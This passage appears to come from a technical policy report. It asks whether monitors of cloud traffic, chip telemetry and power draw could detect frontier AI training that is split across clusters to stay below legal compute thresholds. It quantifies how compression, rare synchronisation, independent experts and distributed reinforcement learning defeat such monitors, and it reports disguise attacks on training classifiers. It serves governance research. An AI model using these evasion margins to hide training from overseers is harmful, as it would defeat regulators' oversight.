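None of their experiments included compression, so its effect would be in addition to what they measured. Covenant-72B is the best evidence that rare synchronisation and heavy compression can work together in a large model, but nobody trained an otherwise identical model in one cluster for comparison. Epoch AI expects the combined loss to be modest and thinks that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, although it doesn't expect every technique to work. It thinks the main obstacle for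 volunteer projects is getting enough chips, but a company that can rent several large clusters doesn't have that problem.

### Testing the exchange threshold

If the "few orders of magnitude" in Seferis and Fist's recipe for D means three, the Llama example with a million updates gives

D = 0.81 × 10^6 / 1,000 ≈ 800 terabytes

The table compares this with what each of two clusters would send if they trained the same model with published settings. The last row combines the longest interval and the strongest compression among these methods, but nobody has demonstrated both in one run.

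| Settings | Reduction in traffic | Terabytes, 1,000,000 updates | Terabytes, 238,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 810,000 | 193,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (H = 100, 8 bits) | 200 | 4,050 | 960 |
| Streaming DiLoCo (H = 100, 4 bits) | 400 | 2,030 | 480 |
| DiLoCo (H = 500, no compression) | 500 | 1,620 | 390 |
| INTELLECT-1's software at its limit (H = 500, 8 bits) | 1,000 | 810 | 190 |
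| Covenant-72B (H = 30, 0.22 bits) | 2,200 | 370 | 88 |
| Covenant-72B's compression with H = 500 | 37,000 | 22 | 5 |

With a million updates, 500 inner steps alone would not keep a cluster below the threshold D, because it would send 1,620 terabytes, twice D. Covenant-72B's settings reduce that total to 370 terabytes, less than half of D. Published methods have therefore eliminated a thousandfold margin.

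The more realistic figure of 238,000 updates makes split training harder to detect. At that number, even uncompressed DiLoCo exchanges less than 800 terabytes, and only the INTELLECT-1 settings and ordinary training exchange more. The thousandfold margin assumed a million updates, about four times as many, so the actual margin is about a quarter as large.

The figures also depend on whether the monitor counts data sent in one direction or both. Seferis and Fist do not specify which D covers. Counting both directions doubles every figure, but a million updates with Covenant-72B's settings still total only 740 terabytes.

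Splitting a run among more clusters can make it easier to detect if the monitor adds up each cluster's traffic with all the others. Suppose ten clusters use Covenant-72B's settings and train for a million rounds. Each pair exchanges 740 terabytes, which is below the threshold D, so a monitor that checks only pairs would miss the run. But each cluster downloads the other nine clusters' updates every round, for a total of about 3,300 terabytes, or four times D. With 238,000 rounds, each cluster would download about 790 terabytes, almost exactly the threshold. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through an online storage service, which would cause the monitor the same problem as any other central server.

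The table's figures are calculated and do not prove that anyone could train a good 405-billion-parameter model this way. Such a model has more than five times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, and training it would use about 75 times as much compute. Covenant-72B's participants together processed about 200 million tokens between synchronisations. With batches of 63 million tokens and the same 30 inner steps, the copies would process 1.9 billion, which is less than twice INTELLECT-1's figure of about one billion. With 500 inner steps they would process more than 30 billion, far more than in any of these experiments. The 88-terabyte figure is therefore a moderate extrapolation, while the five-terabyte figure is closer to a guess at the lower limit.

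### How low the threshold would have to be

To detect a run with Covenant-72B's settings and 238,000 updates, the threshold D would have to be below 88 terabytes. This is about 9,000 times less than the million-update total, so a margin of four orders of magnitude would be just enough. Over a 100-day run, 88 terabytes averages about 80 megabits per second. To allow for the untested combination, D would have to fall to five terabytes, or roughly five megabits per second. That is only about six copies of the finished model, and ordinary customers would often exchange more. Even a threshold that low would miss parts that exchange data only once, at the end of training.

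The result is similar for the trillion-parameter model, with its illustrative D of 2,000 or 200 terabytes. With batches of 63 million tokens and Covenant-72B's settings, each of two clusters would send about 290 terabytes, so the run would be detected if D were 200 terabytes but not if it were 2,000. If the copies synchronised every 100 steps instead of every 30, each cluster would send 87 terabytes, and the run would not be detected at either value.

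A single value of D based on frontier models also leaves smaller runs uncovered, even those large enough for the law to apply. Because traffic is proportional to compute, a run at the EU's threshold generates a hundredth of the traffic of a run at 10^27 operations with the same settings. With Covenant-72B's settings and batches of 63 million tokens, the volumes are as follows.

| Training compute | Terabytes sent by each of two clusters |
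|---|---|
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | 24 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 240 |
| 10^27 (Sacks's figure for leading models) | 2,400 |

A regulator should therefore start from the legal threshold it has to enforce rather than from the largest current model. It could also express D as data per operation. On these figures, the regulator would count two jobs as linked if they exchanged more than about 24 terabytes per 10^25 operations they performed together. This would partly protect harmless long-running jobs, because their compute would grow along with their traffic.

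Any such figure will need revision, though perhaps not very often. Between November 2023 and March 2026, the largest reduction in traffic among these experiments rose from 500-fold to 2,200-fold, while the largest model trained with these methods grew from 400 million parameters to 72.7 billion. So far, researchers have scaled up the models much more than they have reduced the traffic.

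## Can a monitor recognise training and link the parts?

To catch a run of Llama 3's size that used current low-communication methods, the exchange threshold D would have to be below 88 terabytes, and perhaps as low as 5. Many ordinary customers move that much data in a few months, so a monitor needs more evidence than traffic volume. It has to recognise that each cluster is training a model and work out which clusters belong to the same run. Researchers can now recognise training quite well on single machines. They can also link the clusters in a run inside one provider's network, but nobody has yet shown this working across several providers' networks.

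### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Splitting a run does little to hide what each part is doing. Between synchronisations, every cluster trains a full copy of the model, so its chips draw power and use memory much as they would in any other training job. Ansari writes that workload classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across providers, but does not say by how much.

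Classifying workloads is fairly easy when nobody is hiding anything. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested a classifier against customers who try to deceive the monitor. The classifier uses nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature, memory in use and clock speed, sampled once a second. It does not need access to the customer's code, data or model.

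They collected readings from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads (16 according to one of the paper's tables). The non-AI workloads included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Fifty-nine of the training workloads were disguised as something else. The experiments covered 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from one made for laptops to the B200.

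The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses properties of a 30-second stretch of readings, such as average power and how regularly the readings repeat. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.06% of other work as training.

There is a physical reason to expect that a monitor can recognise training. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation, and therefore more energy, than just processing them. A customer can move that energy use around or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

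Over five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on them. Some disguises got past the previous version almost every time, but the retrained classifier caught every disguise it had already seen. For kinds it had not seen, accuracy averaged about 95%, though it fell as low as 43% when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings. Detection was best, at 99.6% or more, when several chips in one server trained together. That is encouraging for detecting split runs, whose parts would each use hundreds of chips, but the largest server in the experiments had only eight.

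The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud customer normally controls only the software running on the rented machine, and the provider can collect the readings at a lower level than that software. A developer who owns the machine could falsify the readings, so a regulator would need chips that protect them from tampering and a secure way to transmit them.

Even a 3% error rate causes trouble when hidden training is rare. Suppose providers host 5,000 large jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of them are really training. With the error rates above, the monitor would flag

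0.989 × 10 ≈ 10 real cases and 0.0306 × 4,990 ≈ 153 false ones

so only about one flagged job in sixteen would be training. In the experiments 97% of the flagged readings were correct, but that was because more than half of the data came from training. Checking each job repeatedly removes random errors. It does not help with a harmless job that resembles training all the time.

### Recognising training from the power supply

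A regulator who doesn't trust the operator can measure electricity use instead. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements falsely indicate training. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published one based on simulated data, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

Their method looks for a rhythm. During each training step, the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and about 30% less while they exchange gradients. In the simulation this cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. But the rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the detector has to follow it:

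1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. For each frame, it measures how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is compared with the typical level in that frame.
3. It searches for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × [ΣL(kⱼ) − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

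where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands out. The second sum subtracts one point for every step the path takes to a neighbouring frequency. A drifting rhythm still scores well, while random fluctuations do not produce a long, smooth path.

The detector found at least 96% of runs that nobody had tried to hide, with the threshold set so that 1% of windows without a main training run caused a false alarm. A simpler test, which looked for a peak at one fixed frequency, found 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

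A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every facility, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they calculate p, roughly the proportion of innocent windows with a score at least as high, and convert it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

The monitor multiplies together the values from each time window as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five. If the windows are independent, an innocent facility has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever causing an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, there were three alarms.

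The detector also did well against deliberate attempts to hide training. Only one of the eight approaches had much success. Its strongest version concealed up to 73% of individual windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. That version also needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the running example, the developer would need 24 parts instead of 13 to keep each below the EU's compute threshold. However, Kimpson and colleagues measured the increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a large one.

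A bigger doubt is whether frontier training steps repeat often enough for the detector to find them. The simulated runs complete between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat ten seconds as a reasonable step time for a 671-billion-parameter model, and Charles and colleagues assumed 26 seconds for a model the size of Llama 3. Steps that long would put the main cycle well below the frequencies the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues say a monitor could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they have not tested this.

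Other equipment can produce a similar rhythm, including servers that process large batches of prompts and a chip's own power controls. A facility may also be allowed to train small models. An inspector who sees a repeating pattern on the meter therefore still has to find out what is causing it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that doesn't need a definition of what training looks like. In this experiment from November, the monitor recorded the electric current of one H200 chip doing the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that differed from the recording. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually about three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

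One false alarm every 8.8 hours is fine for one chip, but at that rate a job with 600 chips would produce about 68 an hour. A monitor could wait until many chips raised an alarm at the same time, since all of them would take part in training, but Kimpson tested only one chip. The monitor can also fail if it is set up with the wrong recording. In one test, it learned only from a chip answering users but set its threshold using idle periods as well. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so the inspector had no warning that it had stopped working. Testing the monitor on a known training job would have exposed that particular fault.

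### Why operation counts are not enough

A monitor can learn little about a job's purpose from a count of its operations. In a game-theoretic report from RAND, Moon and colleagues (2025) found gaps in detection that relies on such counts alone. According to Ansari, they suggest also measuring what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI work consists largely of these operations. Splitting a run lowers the number of operations in each part but should leave this share about the same.

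The measure is more useful for distinguishing AI from other computing, such as weather forecasting, than for distinguishing training from inference, because training and inference consist largely of the same operations. A classifier may correctly identify ten training jobs without showing that they are training the same model. The RAND report also recommends combining technical detection with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which do not depend on a job's size.

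### Grouping machines by their traffic

The best evidence that a provider can link machines comes from software built for maintenance. Companies that rent out large clusters often can't see how customers have arranged their jobs, which makes it hard to tell why a job is slow. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, describes a system that reconstructs this arrangement from network records. The system has been in use on a commercial training platform since October 2024.

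The network's switches record when each transfer began, how long it took, how large it was, and which two addresses it connected. LLMPrism doesn't examine the contents. It finds the jobs as follows:

1. Each chip begins in a group of its own.
2. The software goes through about one minute of transfers. Whenever two chips have exchanged data, it merges their groups.
3. It compares the remaining groups with a map of which chips are in which machine, and merges any groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

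The last step is necessary because switches cannot record traffic inside a machine. Suppose a job uses eight machines with eight chips each. Between machines, the first chips may exchange data only with each other, the second chips only with each other, and so on, so the switches would show eight separate groups. Since all eight groups span the same eight machines, LLMPrism identifies them as one job.

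On a cluster of 2,880 chips, the software found 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic, and the company's internal customers confirmed the result. Jiang and colleagues also used the records to work out how each job divided its model. Copies of a model that synchronise their gradients exchange large amounts of data in transfers of different sizes, while chips holding successive layers exchange small transfers of a constant size. On five jobs with 1,024 chips each, the software told these two kinds of traffic apart with 100% accuracy. It also reconstructed when each training step took place, with an error of less than 0.3%.

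This is good evidence that a provider could find two halves of an ordinary data-parallel run on its own network, even if the customer had rented them under different names. The grouping procedure is nearly the same as the faster version of Algorithm 2, which follows links between jobs until it finds no more jobs. But the customers in these tests had no reason to hide, and LLMPrism links two chips after any exchange, however small. That is reasonable on a network that carries only training traffic, where chips in different jobs have nothing to send each other.

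### From one network to several

Traffic between clusters is much more varied, since a cluster may contact storage services, software repositories, users and other offices of the same company. If a monitor merged every pair of clusters that had ever exchanged data, it would soon put most of its customers in one group. The monitor therefore needs a threshold such as D, which LLMPrism does not need.

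A one-minute recording is also too short. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes between exchanges that typically took 103 seconds within the United States, so a one-minute recording made at a random time would have only about a 7% chance of overlapping with an exchange. The monitor would have to keep records for hours or days to find a pattern, and innocent connections would accumulate in the meantime.

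When training is split between two providers, neither has all the information that LLMPrism uses. Each can record that a cluster sent data to an outside address, but the address may belong to a gateway or a rented server rather than to the other cluster. Neither provider has a map of the other's machines. Kryś and colleagues think a monitor might still link the parts using data volumes and internet addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information.

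If the providers did share their records, a monitor would need only the times and sizes of large transfers. It could compare those leaving one cluster with those arriving at another. If the data took a direct route, a transfer of the same size arriving moments later would be strong evidence of a connection. Routing the data through a storage service or changing its size along the way would make the transfers harder to match. Researchers have not published a test of this method on training jobs at different providers.

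### A test on two machines

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared the network traffic of training and inference, and included training that uses a low-communication method. They rented two machines with two A100 chips each, connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Ordinary training of two small language models sent about two to three gigabytes per second between the machines (a separate graph of five-minute averages shows about one). Inference with a 70-billion-parameter model sent about ten kilobytes per second, roughly 200,000 times less than two gigabytes.

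They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronising the two copies every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The steady traffic gave way to bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second with long gaps between them. These bursts still set off the monitor, which raised an alert when traffic exceeded one megabyte per second or two gigabytes in an hour.

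The hourly alert level of two gigabytes adds up to 4.8 terabytes over 100 days, which is close to the lowest value of D considered so far. With Covenant-72B's settings and 238,000 updates, each half of the Llama-sized run would send 88 terabytes in that time, or about 37 gigabytes an hour, far above the alert level. The untested combination of Covenant-72B's compression with 500 inner steps would send about 2.2 gigabytes an hour for a run of that size, just above the alert level. For a run at the EU's threshold, the same combination would average only 0.6 gigabytes an hour, which is below it.

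An alert this sensitive is reasonable for a cluster whose owner claims it only answers users in text, but would be much less useful for cloud customers in general.

The experiment was also very small, using only four chips. At two bytes per parameter, a full update of the model is 16 gigabytes, so 100 gigabytes amounts to only a few synchronisations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not try compressing the updates. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, too slow to measure short bursts accurately, and they found hourly totals more reliable than momentary speeds. They also left some network connections unmonitored. Most importantly, the monitoring software ran on machines controlled by the party it was supposed to check. A cloud provider that measured traffic on its own switches would not have this problem.

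### Innocent traffic

Some harmless work came close to the alert levels or exceeded them. Loading a model before inference exceeded the limit immediately. A 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which equals nearly three days of traffic at the hourly alert level. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. A server handling twice as many requests would probably exceed one megabyte per second, and even the measured peak would total 2.5 gigabytes over an hour.

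These examples would matter less if D were 80 terabytes over 100 days. But a company that copies a 671-billion-parameter model between two clusters every day, perhaps because it keeps improving the model, would still exceed D, moving about 134 terabytes in that time. So would a company that backs up a terabyte every night, which adds up to 100 terabytes.

A backup counts only if the monitor includes storage services among the jobs it links. Leaving these services out removes many false alarms, but the monitor then misses runs like Covenant-72B. If it includes them, it links unrelated customers. For example, if 200 customers download data from the same service and the monitor follows links through it, it connects all 19,900 pairs of customers (200 × 199 / 2).

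A provider could reduce this problem by linking customers only when one downloads files that another has recently uploaded. This would link copies of a model that exchange updates through shared files, but not two companies that just use the same public dataset. The monitor would need the storage service's records of who uploaded and downloaded each file, and another company may run that service.

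### How lowering D multiplies false alarms

There is no public data on how much traffic passes between large jobs at cloud companies, so the following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a monitor follows 2,000 jobs for 100 days. Each job uses about 600 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier ten-job example, so any two linked jobs have a combined rate above R, which triggers an inspection of the customer. Suppose also that ten innocent pairs exchange more than 800 terabytes, and that the number of innocent pairs exchanging more than D is inversely proportional to D. If the links are scattered at random among the jobs, the result is as follows.

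| D over 100 days | Innocent links | Innocent groups flagged | Jobs in those groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 terabytes | 10 | 10 | 20 | usually 2 jobs |
| 80 terabytes | 100 | about 90 | about 190 | a few jobs |
| 5 terabytes | 1,600 | about 110 | about 1,600 | about 1,280 jobs |

Suppose there is also one concealed run, whose parts exchange 88 terabytes in each direction. With a threshold of 800 terabytes, the monitor flags ten innocent groups and misses the run. With a threshold of 80 terabytes, it flags the run and about 90 innocent groups, so an inspector who chose one flagged group at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the run.

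At five terabytes, the number of groups hardly rises, but the groups stop being useful. Once the average job has more than one innocent link, small groups begin to join into a giant one. If c is the average number of links per job, the giant group contains a share s of all jobs, where

s = 1 − e^(−cs)

Here c is 1.6 and s is about 0.64, so nearly two-thirds of the jobs end up in a single group. At least one part of a concealed ten-part run would almost certainly have an innocent link to that group, so the monitor would count the whole run as part of it. The monitor would then add the run's compute to that of more than a thousand unrelated jobs and get a meaningless total.

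Real links would not be random. Most would probably join jobs that belong to the same company or use the same service, so the groups might stay separate for longer or merge sooner. But a D low enough to catch the training methods that exchange the least data could still connect too many customers. A monitor that has to use such a low value should examine each pair of jobs more closely before following links to other jobs.

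### Signals that separate training from other traffic

The direction of traffic is probably the easiest thing to check. Loading a model moves data only one way, and so do most backups and downloads. Copies of a model that are being trained together have to both send and receive updates. The amounts may be unequal, as with Covenant-72B, where each participant downloaded far more than it uploaded. The monitor should therefore look for repeated traffic in both directions rather than an exact balance. Databases that keep copies at two sites would also pass this test.

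Regular timing is stronger evidence of training. Backups may also be regular, but they usually happen once a day, while the INTELLECT-1 training run exchanged updates about every 40 minutes and the Covenant-72B run about every 21. Kryś and colleagues warn that the developer can make the timing less regular. However, delaying an exchange also delays the training or makes each copy of the model work with older updates.

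Parts of one run also tend to start and finish at about the same time. If one part fails, the others may have to wait, so their pauses should match too. This evidence is weaker for systems like Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets clusters leave and rejoin while the rest continue.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a real split run has a 90% chance of showing each of three signals. Of the innocent groups, 20% have substantial traffic in both directions, 30% have regular timing and 10% have matching start dates. If the signals are independent, the monitor can multiply the original odds of 1 to 90 by the strength of each:

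(1/90) × (0.9/0.2) × (0.9/0.3) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.35

If a group shows all three signals, the odds that it is a real training run rise from 1 in 90 to slightly better than even. On average, fewer than one of the 90 innocent groups would show all three. But a real run would lack at least one signal 27% of the time, so a monitor would do better to score each group than to dismiss it after one missing signal.

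The signals are not really independent. A company that launches the same service in two places on the same day, with a database that constantly updates both, could show all three without training anything. Workload classification would help here because it could show that the clusters are answering users. It would not help with a laboratory that trains several models at once and regularly moves data between them. The only difference between that laboratory's activity and what the monitor is looking for is that the jobs are training different models.

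Power readings might help with such cases. In ordinary data-parallel training, every chip waits for the slowest, so two clusters that synchronise at every step should speed up and slow down together, while clusters training separate models would each keep their own rhythm. In low-communication training, the clusters run independently most of the time but may still pause together when they synchronise. INTELLECT-1's chips stopped computing during each exchange, whereas Streaming DiLoCo keeps them working, leaving less of a pause to detect. Kimpson and colleagues used the rhythm only to recognise training at one site, and nobody has yet tested whether it can link two sites.

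## What if the parts train almost independently?

The signals that could link two clusters, such as two-way traffic and matching pauses, all come from copies of a model exchanging updates while they train. But developers can also train the parts of a model with no contact between them and combine them at the end. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail in that case. Researchers have made this kind of training work much better since 2022. However, the parts still begin as copies of one model trained in the ordinary way, and that shared start limits how much compute a developer can hide.

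### Training experts separately

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained language models as follows.

1. They trained one seed model on a mixture of text.
2. They copied it and gave each copy to a separate group of chips.
3. Each group trained its copy on one kind of text, such as legal documents or computer code, without communicating with the others. Each copy became an expert in its subject.
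4. At the end, they collected the experts. They could run several on the same text and combine the predictions, or average the experts' parameters into a single model of the original size.

Eight experts with 1.3 billion parameters each reached a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for one ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. The experts had an advantage in that comparison because they had 10.4 billion parameters in total, but the averaged model also had a lower perplexity than the ordinary one. The experts had to specialise, because models trained on random portions of the data did not combine well.

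A collection of separate models is awkward to train further. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the experts into a mixture-of-experts model, a single network in which a small component called a router sends each token through only some of the experts. They made three copies of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained them on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, with 453 billion tokens in all. They then placed certain layers from the three copies and the original side by side as four experts, averaged the remaining layers, and trained the whole network on another 80 billion tokens.

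This joint phase took 23% of the compute used to train Llama 2 further. The finished model averaged 47.9 on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning. A similar model that trained jointly from the start, with slightly more compute, averaged 47.3.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) showed in *FlexOlmo* that the joint phase is not strictly necessary. They trained each expert alongside the same frozen copy of the seed model's layers, so that every expert learned to work with those layers. Each expert also had its own piece of the router, and combining the experts only required putting these pieces together. A version with four experts scored an average of 46.7, or 47.8 after a little extra training of the router. Joint training averaged 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with the same data, which took twice the compute. The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters, of which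 each token uses 20 billion.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. They added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a seven-billion-parameter model, and its average score was 49.1. Retraining one model on everything gave 50.5, with the largest advantage in code (59.6 against 49.9). When they instead averaged the parameters of models that had trained separately on large amounts of specialised text, the result barely worked, scoring 6.5. They think the models had drifted too far apart.

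Dividing a model's experts among nodes does not always remove the traffic between them. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), each node trains only some of the experts, but the nodes keep synchronising, and communication falls by at most a third compared with earlier decentralised methods.

### One transfer per part

Suppose eight clusters each train an expert the size of the largest Llama 3 model, or about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Collecting all eight in one place moves

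8 × 0.8 = 6.4 terabytes

Each cluster also has to download the 0.8-terabyte seed model at the start, so no expert's cluster moves more than 1.6 terabytes in the whole run. In ordinary data-parallel training of the same model, each of two clusters would send 193,000 terabytes. Even an exchange threshold D of five terabytes, the lowest considered so far, would not link any of the experts' clusters.

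Lowering D further would not help, because the eight jobs exchange no data with each other and the developer can collect the experts after all the jobs have ended. The parallel test in Algorithm 2 would therefore not add up their compute.

The sequential test does not need traffic, but it too would miss part of the run. If one customer owned all the jobs, the test could add up the compute from the seed model's job, one expert's job and the joint phase, because they ran one after another. It would leave out the other seven experts, because they trained at the same time as that one.

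### What a monitor could still find

The rate threshold R, about 900 H100-equivalents, still applies to each part, so it would catch anyone who trained experts on clusters above that size. But a cluster just below R, running at 40% of peak speed, performs about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 18 months. Six such clusters could together reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in that time. The developer would need somewhat more than six if the 18 months also had to cover the seed model and the joint phase.

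A monitor that kept records of finished jobs could check whether several clusters downloaded a file of the same size before they began training, which would suggest a common starting model. This is weak evidence if the model is public, because many unrelated customers download popular models. An unpublished starting model would be much stronger evidence, but the monitor would have to confirm that the files were identical, perhaps by comparing hashes, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

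Collecting the experts in one place is another clue. Eight uploads of the same size, followed by a new training job at the cluster that received them, would be hard to explain as a coincidence. However, the developer could compress the files differently, send them weeks apart, or carry all 6.4 terabytes to the last cluster on one hard drive.

The joint phase is a training job with its own measurable compute. In a run of 10^26 operations with the proportions in *Branch-Train-MiX*, the joint phase would use about 5 × 10^24, well above the 10^24 at which Algorithm 1 flags a job. FlexOlmo's router training used five billion of the model's roughly 1.4 trillion training tokens. The same share of 10^26 operations would be roughly 4 × 10^23, too little to flag. Even a flagged joint phase adds only its own compute to the total. To count the rest, an inspector would have to trace the job's starting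 parameters back to the jobs that produced them.

### The shared starting model

Independent training is less useful for evasion than the small transfers suggest, because the copies start from a seed model that has to be trained first. Sukhbaatar and colleagues copied Llama 2, which had already trained on two trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, that training took 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 77% of the compute in their finished model, and the remaining 23% came after the copies separated.

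Let f be the share of compute that goes into the seed model, and L the most compute that a developer can put into one job without triggering the rule. If the seed model is the largest job, the most compute the finished model can contain is

C = L / f

| Experiment | Share used before the split (f) | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, eight experts | 50% | 2 × L |
| FlexOlmo, full version | 71% | 1.4 × L |
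| Branch-Train-MiX | 77% | 1.3 × L |
| FlexOlmo method applied to OLMo 2 | 98% | 1.02 × L |

(The FlexOlmo shares are based on tokens, so they are approximate.)

A developer who copied these proportions could at most double the compute that fits under the threshold. Using less compute for the seed model would raise that limit. Li and colleagues found that running the experts together worked about as well across a wide range of seed compute, but that the seed phase was important for averaging them into one model. A developer could also download a seed model that someone else had trained and published, and its compute would not appear in the developer's own records.

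### Specialists in near-frontier models

Seferis and Fist wrote that developers of frontier models had only tested joint training of the experts. That is no longer a complete description of how developers build large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token meets 49 billion. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained it as a whole on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about

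6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. From that base, DeepSeek separately trained specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The student model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it to reduce

w₁ × KL₁ + w₂ × KL₂ + … + w_n × KL_n

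Here KLᵢ measures how far the student's predictions are from those of specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. DeepSeek estimated that the resulting model was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each in a similar way. At two bytes per parameter, the twelve total six terabytes, nearly the same size as the eight experts in the earlier calculation.

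Distillation is one stage where the monitor could look for large transfers between clusters. For each token, DeepSeek's method compares the probabilities of more than 100,000 possible next tokens. If the specialists stayed on their own clusters and sent these probabilities to the student at two bytes each, they would send 200 terabytes for every billion tokens. Moving ten specialists of DeepSeek's size to the student's cluster would require sending only 32 terabytes, so a developer has good reason to move them.

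These models are strong evidence that independently trained specialists can contribute to a near-frontier model, but much weaker evidence that specialists could replace the shared training that comes first. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that existing ways of combining specialists fall short when the specialists have moved far from their common starting point, and proposes a method that does better. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that averaging narrow specialists improved one skill at the expense of another, and that giving each specialist a mixture of goals reduced the problem.

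The shared part may still become a smaller fraction of the total. Suppose a developer uses 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train the base model and the same amount again, split across ten separate specialists. The finished model takes 1.9 × 10^25 operations in total, nearly twice the EU's threshold, but no single job exceeds that threshold. The base model's cluster would far exceed R, but an inspector who looked only at that job would find a run just under the EU's threshold. As developers use more compute for the later stages, they can put more of it in jobs that don't need to exchange data.

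### Reinforcement learning at many sites

Reinforcement learning also lets most of a run's chips work far from the rest, because the machines that generate attempts can be separate from the smaller group that updates the parameters. Kryś and colleagues explain that initial training on text needs one forward pass for each backward pass, whereas reinforcement learning can use 1,000. The generating machines send back only their texts and scores, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. They also need less equipment, since a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

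In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used outside contributors around the world to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. They reported that their model improved on QwQ-32B, a leading model of that size. Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison where the INTELLECT-2 model seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the distributed method may not be the reason.

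The generating machines need new parameters as the model improves, and this is where most of the traffic used to be. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite a run in which sending a 32-billion-parameter model to the generating machines took 62 gigabytes and an average of 14 minutes per round. They noticed that about 99% of the parameters do not change from one step to the next once the computer rounds them to 16 bits. Reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, and one smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter usually disappears in the rounding. (The training machines keep more precise copies, so small changes can still build up.)

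Sending only the parameters that changed reduced each update of a seven-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The generating machines ended up with the same parameters as they would have after a full update. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction.

If this also works for a trillion-parameter model, an update would shrink from two terabytes to 20 gigabytes. Each generating cluster would receive 20 terabytes over 1,000 updates, or 200 terabytes over 10,000. Smaller updates would also make a limit on connection speed less effective. At ten megabits per second, sending an update for a 671-billion-parameter model would take about three hours instead of 12 days.

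The returning texts are short, but they can add up. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. One cluster in the earlier ten-job example performs 5 × 10^24 operations in eight months at 40% of peak speed. With a trillion-parameter model, it would generate

5 × 10^24 / (2 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^12 tokens

or about five terabytes at two bytes per token. With only 49 billion parameters in use per token, as in DeepSeek-V4, the same compute would produce about 100 terabytes. Real totals would probably be lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than this. A D of 80 terabytes might therefore catch one such run and miss another that used just as much compute.

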